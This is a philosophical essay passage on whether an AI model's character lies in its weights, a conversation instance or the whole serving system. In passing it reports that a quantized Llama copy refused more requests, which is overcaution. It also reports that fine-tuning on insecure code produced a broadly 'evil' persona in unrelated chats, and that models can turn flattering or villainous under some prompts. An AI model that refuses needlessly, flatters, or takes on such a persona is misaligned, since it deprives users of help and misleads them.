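Beckmann and Butlin prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model running in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. The distinction between a virtual instance and a thread matters when a company switches models partway through a conversation. When Claude Fable 5 passed a request to Opus 4.8, the thread continued but a new virtual instance took over.

#### Replies from each side

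These arguments don't defeat the weights view, because the character of the thing a user talks to need not originate in that thing. Millions of separate conversations can share a habit because they all run on the same weights. A defender of the view can also accept that behaviour varies with context. The weights determine how the model responds to each prompt, so its character can include being frank under one prompt and flattering under another.

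Those who attribute character to the whole system can reply that attributing it to the weights makes it too broad. Congdon notes that one instruction to play a villain reverses a model's apparent beliefs. If the weights' character includes the villain, the helpful assistant and every other role, it doesn't describe anyone in particular, and a prompt has to select the character that users meet.

The best answer for the weights is that post-training makes one role the default. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which training on insecure code gave models a broadly "evil" persona that also appeared in unrelated conversations. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to such personas. Beckmann and Butlin therefore include among their views a model-persona view, which takes both the model and its persona into account.

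Most of the disagreement about prompts is therefore about what to call their effects. Serving faults are a more serious test of whether character belongs to the whole system, because the weights don't determine what a broken sampler does. If it does, Claude did become more careless in August 2025, but only on Anthropic's own service and at certain batch sizes. That is a fair description of the service customers received, but a strange way to describe a character.

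Compression is a harder case for the weights view. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama consistently refused more requests than the original, although nobody had retrained it. Applied consistently, the view implies that the copy is a different set of weights with a slightly different character, because its stored numbers had changed. A company could then change a chatbot's character without any training, by storing the model in fewer bits.
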